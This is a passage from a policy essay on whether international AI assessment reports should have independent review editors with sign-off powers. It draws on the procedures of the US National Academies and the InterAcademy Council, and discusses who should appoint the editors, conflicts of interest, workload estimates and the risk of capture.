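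An editor with the power to issue a statement could threaten to name writers in it unless they soften a sentence, much as a government can threaten to add a dissent note. An editor who disagrees with a forecast could also present a scientific opinion as a procedural complaint. The rules could limit the statement to whether the writers answered an objection, and require the editor to log every request for a change to the text.

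The last power is to withhold sign-off, so that the report can't come out until the editor is satisfied. This power gives the Nairobi reviewer the best chance of a serious answer, but it is also the most dangerous, because AI reports have to be ready for fixed events such as the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 or the UN's Global Dialogue. An editor who refuses to sign in the last week could get the writers to agree to almost anything. But if the writers hand over their replies that week, the editor can also come under pressure to sign because everyone is waiting.

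Someone must be able to overrule a refusal to sign off, or one person's illness or grudge could stop the whole report. Two institutions that use sign-off have already had to decide who should have that power.

### How the US National Academies do it

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private institution that advises the government under a charter from Congress. Committees of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts write their reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016) reprints the academies' own booklets about the process. When the booklets came out, the academies were producing 200 to 300 reports a year, and a study usually took six months to two years.

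Federal agencies pay for most of the National Academies' studies. The programme units that run the studies presumably want to deliver them on time, so the academies don't let them control review. A Report Review Committee, whose members come from the three academies, oversees it instead. In 2010, according to the InterAcademy Council, this committee had about 30 members, took its staff from outside the programme units and reported directly to the governing board. The National Academies' page *Report Review Committee* now lists 16 members.

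The steps below come from the National Academies' current review guidelines and their *Principles and practices that guide our work*. The written summary in step 2 and the rule on replies in step 3 come from the IAC's 2010 description, so the academies may have changed them since.

1. All the authors agree that the draft is ready. It goes to outside experts, and the authors receive their comments with the names removed.
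2. One or two outside experts oversee the review of that report. Their title has been "monitor" or "coordinator". Soon after the comments arrive, they write a summary of the most significant issues.
3. The authors consider every comment. They reply in writing to the issues in the summary, and to any other substantive comment that they disagreed with and made no change for.
4. The monitors judge the replies and the revised draft. They can suggest more revisions or recommend sign-off.
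5. The academies' Office of Peer Review decides whether to sign off.
6. All the authors approve the final text. After that, nobody may change it except to make minor editorial corrections.

Nobody may release the report or disclose its findings before the review is complete, and the sponsors get no chance to suggest changes. The authors "must respond to, but need not agree with" the reviewers, so they keep control of the content. A committee member who can't accept the consensus may write a dissent.

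Under step 3, authors write a reply only when they reject a comment. If they accept it, the revised text serves as the reply. This saves more work than anything the IAC proposed for the IPCC. Step 6 prevents authors from changing a chapter after its final check, which has been a problem for the IPCC more than once. It would have barred Ben Santer from revising his chapter in December 1995, regardless of his reasons.

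The academies' system is much less open. They keep the drafts, comments and replies confidential even after publication. For one report, the National Academies tell readers that Susan Hanson of Clark University coordinated the review and that five named people took part, but not what they objected to. If a monitor accepted a string of replies like "More references added", nobody outside could find out. At the IPCC, anyone can read the replies, but nobody has to sign off on them. An AI report could require a sign-off and also publish the review record.

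The monitors are also only partly independent. The academies regard every report as their own product, and their office makes the final decision. During review, they also consider institutional policies on matters such as titles, summaries and legal questions. An institution worried about losing a sponsor could use that part of the review to soften a report. Nothing in the rules suggests this has happened, but confidentiality would make it hard to detect.

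### How the IAC reviewed its own report

The IAC used a similar system for its 2010 report on the IPCC, with 12 reviewers, two monitors and a confidential draft. The reviewers didn't see the final version before it came out. The whole review took place in August, and the report came out on the 30th, so a review with monitors can be fast when the report is short and there are few reviewers.

The InterAcademy Council's guidelines also cover what happens when the monitors refuse to sign. The authors respond in writing, and the monitors evaluate the responses. If the two sides are still deadlocked after several attempts, the IAC's two Co-chairs settle the matter and have the final say on whether to recommend publication, so the monitors can delay a report but can't stop it.

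The same Co-chairs appoint the reviewers and the monitors. In 2010 they chose Kurt Lambeck and Ralph Cicerone, who both sat on the InterAcademy Council (IAC) Board, which approved publication. Cicerone was president of the US National Academy of Sciences and therefore also chaired the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm. Four of the seven staff who worked on the report came from that council. The Board hadn't written the report, so this arrangement met the standard that the IAC set for the IPCC, but only just, and an IPCC author who felt badly treated could have criticized it.

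For an AI report, the IAC's deadlock rule needs a time limit and a disclosure requirement. One version would let the editor withhold sign-off for up to seven days if a significant objection has no proper answer or if somebody changed the text after review. After that, the Chair could publish anyway, but the editor's refusal would appear at the front of the report. The Chair could still rule on a complaint about his own work, but readers would know that he had. The UN panel has no one with his authority, so overruling the editor would require a recorded vote of its 40 members.

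### Who should appoint the editors?

By the IAC's standard, editors are independent only if people with no role in writing the report both choose and supervise them. Both conditions matter, because an editor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to please whoever makes that decision. If editors depend on the Chair, who already has a veto, the Chair would mostly control their veto too.

The IAC doubted that any scientific body had both the legitimacy and the capacity to do this for the IPCC. Capacity is a much smaller worry for AI, because the 2026 AI report has only three main chapters, while a single IPCC volume in 2007 had 20, each with two or more review editors. Legitimacy is still a problem, and each obvious candidate has a weakness.

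Science academies have the most experience. In the National Research Council's *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002), a committee recommended that UN bodies commission science advice from independent organisations, and named the IAC as one that could provide it. In the chapter *Elements of Science Advice*, the committee saw special value in letting the scientific community choose its own advisers. But the academies aren't neutral about AI reports. Bengio lists the Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences among the organisations that reviewed the 2026 report, so these two would have to stay out of choosing the people who judge replies to their own comments. Academies may also know fewer of the people who work in companies and small institutes, where much of the research on AI risk is done.

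The governments that nominate the Expert Advisory Panel could easily appoint the editors, and they might trust the result more. But their nominees are reviewers, so the governments would be choosing who judges their own objections. The appointments could also cause a diplomatic dispute. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026. It also reports an objection that the panel's mandate went too far.

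A UN office would have to be new. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the existing Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies helped assess the candidates for the UN panel. Its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the panel's secretariat and was also the UN's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel of the other report. The UK government lists Bengio as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which otherwise sounds more suitable.

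According to the summary published by the National Academies, the committee proposed in 2002 that UN bodies appoint science advisers, who would organise peer review and whose service would act as a buffer against politics. The committee also said this buffer might fail because candidates for senior UN posts need their home countries' endorsement, and governments have sometimes distrusted what secretariat staff wrote.

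On balance, a network of academies looks like the best choice to appoint the review editor, provided it recruits through an open call and publishes the proposed names for comment, as the US academies do with their study committees. Governments and the Chair could then object to a conflict of interest without picking a replacement. The appointment should last for a whole edition, and the Chair shouldn't be able to end it early.

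### Who is left to serve?

Bengio chairs the 2026 AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes the other report. Four of the UN panel's 40 listed members, including Bengio, also had a role in the AI Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on the July 2025 list of the report's Expert Advisory Panel. None of the report's 33 writers is on the UN panel. The nominees may have changed between July 2025 and publication, so the true overlap could be slightly different.

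Four people is fewer than one might expect in a small field, but they include the person with the most influence over both texts. Looser ties are more common. Schölkopf and Bengio have written a paper together, and Schölkopf's institute in Tübingen also employs Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter of the 2026 report. Qinghua Lu of the UN panel has written with Liming Zhu, Australia's nominee for the other report. Barring every colleague and co-author would exclude far more people than barring only contributors.

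Even so, plenty of people would remain. The 2026 report names about 160 writers, advisers, nominees and informal reviewers, and the UN panel adds 36 more people. Barring all of them would remove about 200 people, while more than 2,600 applied to join the UN panel, though applying doesn't prove competence. A shortage is more likely in narrow subjects such as biological risk or the loss of control over AI systems, where many of the people who could judge a technical reply have already helped with one report or the other.

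A review editor doesn't always need specialist knowledge. David Saltz found the contradiction in the glacier passage without being a glacier expert. In *Elements of Science Advice*, the National Academies recommend giving study committees a few members from outside the subject, because they ask questions that specialists don't. Each chapter of an AI report could have two review editors, one a specialist and the other someone who has run reviews in another field, perhaps a former IPCC review editor.

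The specialist will probably have taken a public position already. The same text describes this problem in genetic engineering, where nearly every competent expert had declared a view or had a stake in a company, and recommends disclosure and a balanced group. People who reviewed the last edition should still be eligible to edit the next one, which would make about 70 informal reviewers from 2026 available. Writers could wait one edition before serving.

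If the same people shape both reports, the same mistake can also appear in both, and governments may then take the second report as confirmation of the first. Better editors can only partly fix this problem.

### How many hours would it take?

The 2007 Asia chapter drew 1,553 comments over its two drafts. At five minutes each, one person would need about 129 hours to check them. Five minutes is enough to read the comment, the reply and the passage, but not to consult a paper such as Hayley Fowler's.

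If each of the 2026 AI report's reviewers sent 20 comments, as assumed earlier, the editors would have about 3,500 to check. For a short update like those of autumn 2025, about 60 people might send ten comments each, or about 600 in all. Both totals are guesses.

Editors could also divide their time less evenly among comments. They could spend a minute reading each comment to pick out the most significant tenth, then 20 minutes on each of those and five minutes each on one in ten of the rest.

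| Hours of work (rounded) | Asia chapter, 2007 | Yearly AI report | Short AI update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,553 | 3,500 (assumed) | 600 (assumed) |
| Five minutes on every comment | 129 | 292 | 50 |
| Selective: first reading | 26 | 58 | 10 |
| Selective: the significant tenth | 52 | 117 | 20 |
| Selective: sample of the rest | 12 | 26 | 5 |
| Selective: total | 89 | 201 | 35 |

The selective method takes about 30% less time and gives the serious objections four times as much attention. Its weakness is that an editor could easily overlook a comment as short as Saltz's on the first reading.

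With three editors, one for each main chapter, the yearly report would take each of them about 67 hours. A workable calendar might be:

- four weeks for comments;
- one week for the editors to sort them and write their summary;
- four weeks for the writers to revise and reply;
- two weeks for the final check;
- one week for disputes.

This review schedule takes 12 weeks. The review editors add about four of those weeks, since the writers already need the rest to collect comments and revise. The 2026 team had roughly 27 weeks between the end of planning and publication, and wrote two updates in the same period. The schedule would have fit, but it would have left only 15 weeks for drafting and production.

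It works best if the writers send their replies in weekly batches, because the editors could then spread their checking over six weeks, at about eight hours a week each. If all the replies arrived at the end, each editor would need 24 hours a week for two weeks, which few people with a university job could manage at short notice.

The result depends heavily on the number of comments. If reviewers sent 50 each instead of 20, the work would grow to about 500 hours, and the report would need seven or eight editors. Paying the editors would be sensible, with the money held by whoever appoints them. At any plausible rate, a few hundred hours would cost the governments behind the report little.

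For a short update, two editors could each do the work in about 17 hours. The review would take less than three weeks, with a week for comments, two days for sorting, a week for replies and three days for checking. A last-minute note like the one Bengio wrote about OpenAI's o3 couldn't wait that long, but it could include a warning that nobody has reviewed it.

The UN panel would have just enough time to use the 12-week calendar for its next annual report. If it sent out a draft on 1 February 2027, the last step would end on 26 April, a week before the Global Dialogue opens.

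### Delay, blame, capture and false comfort

The people who run AI reports would probably object first to the delay. Four extra weeks are tolerable once a year, but a new model can make a chapter out of date in that time. The delay matters more for a brief on a current event. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the attack, and a three-week review would have taken up a large part of that time. However, a wrong claim in an official brief about loss of control could do more harm than publishing the brief late. The seven-day limit also prevents the worst delay, an indefinite wait for one signature.

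Some will worry about who is to blame for a mistake once an editor has signed. The National Academies name the people who oversaw the review in the report itself, then state that responsibility for the content "rests entirely with" the authors and the institution. An AI report could print the same sentence. That would settle who is formally responsible, but writers might still check their own work less carefully if they know someone else will look at it.

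Capture is a more serious danger. A company, a government or one school of thought about AI risk could get its own people appointed, and they would then judge every reply to their allies' comments inadequate. Disclosure and paired editors help, as does the limit on the editor's powers, because a faction would gain little from a post that can only delay a report for a week. The editor's published statement would be more useful to a faction, but the Chair can answer it on the same page.

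The hardest objection to answer is that review editors can give false assurance. The glacier chapter had review editors, and their names in the volume may have made readers more confident in a false date. Gill already called the UN panel's first report "independently verified", so UN officials would probably not be more careful with a report signed by a review editor. The *Elements of Science Advice* chapter states firmly that reviewers look for errors and gaps and don't certify the result. The editor's statement should give the number of replies the editor read and list what nobody checked, such as a company's unpublished data. Some officials will ignore that information, which no rule about review editors can prevent.

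### Which parts are untested?

Several of these features are already in use, though use doesn't prove that they prevent errors.

| Feature | Where it exists | What is uncertain for AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders judge the written replies | National Academies, IAC | Whether it works when reviewers include companies and governments |
| Editors summarise the main issues | National Academies, as of 2010 | Whether short but important comments get lost |
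| No changes after sign-off | National Academies | How to handle a major new model in the last weeks |
| Someone can overrule a refusal to sign | IAC | Whether a Chair should do it for his own report |
| A public statement of unresolved points | METR's reviews for Anthropic, in part | Whether many authors and governments would accept it |
| A seven-day hold, with the refusal printed | Conjecture | Whether a Chair would simply wait it out |
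| Academies appoint editors for AI reports | Conjecture | Whether governments would accept their choice |
| Minutes per comment and size of sample | Conjecture | Nearly everything, until an AI report counts its comments |

The seven-day hold is the most speculative of these. It depends on a Chair being embarrassed to publish despite a printed refusal, which seems likely the first time. If Chairs did so in every edition, readers might stop noticing, and the hold would have little more force than advice.
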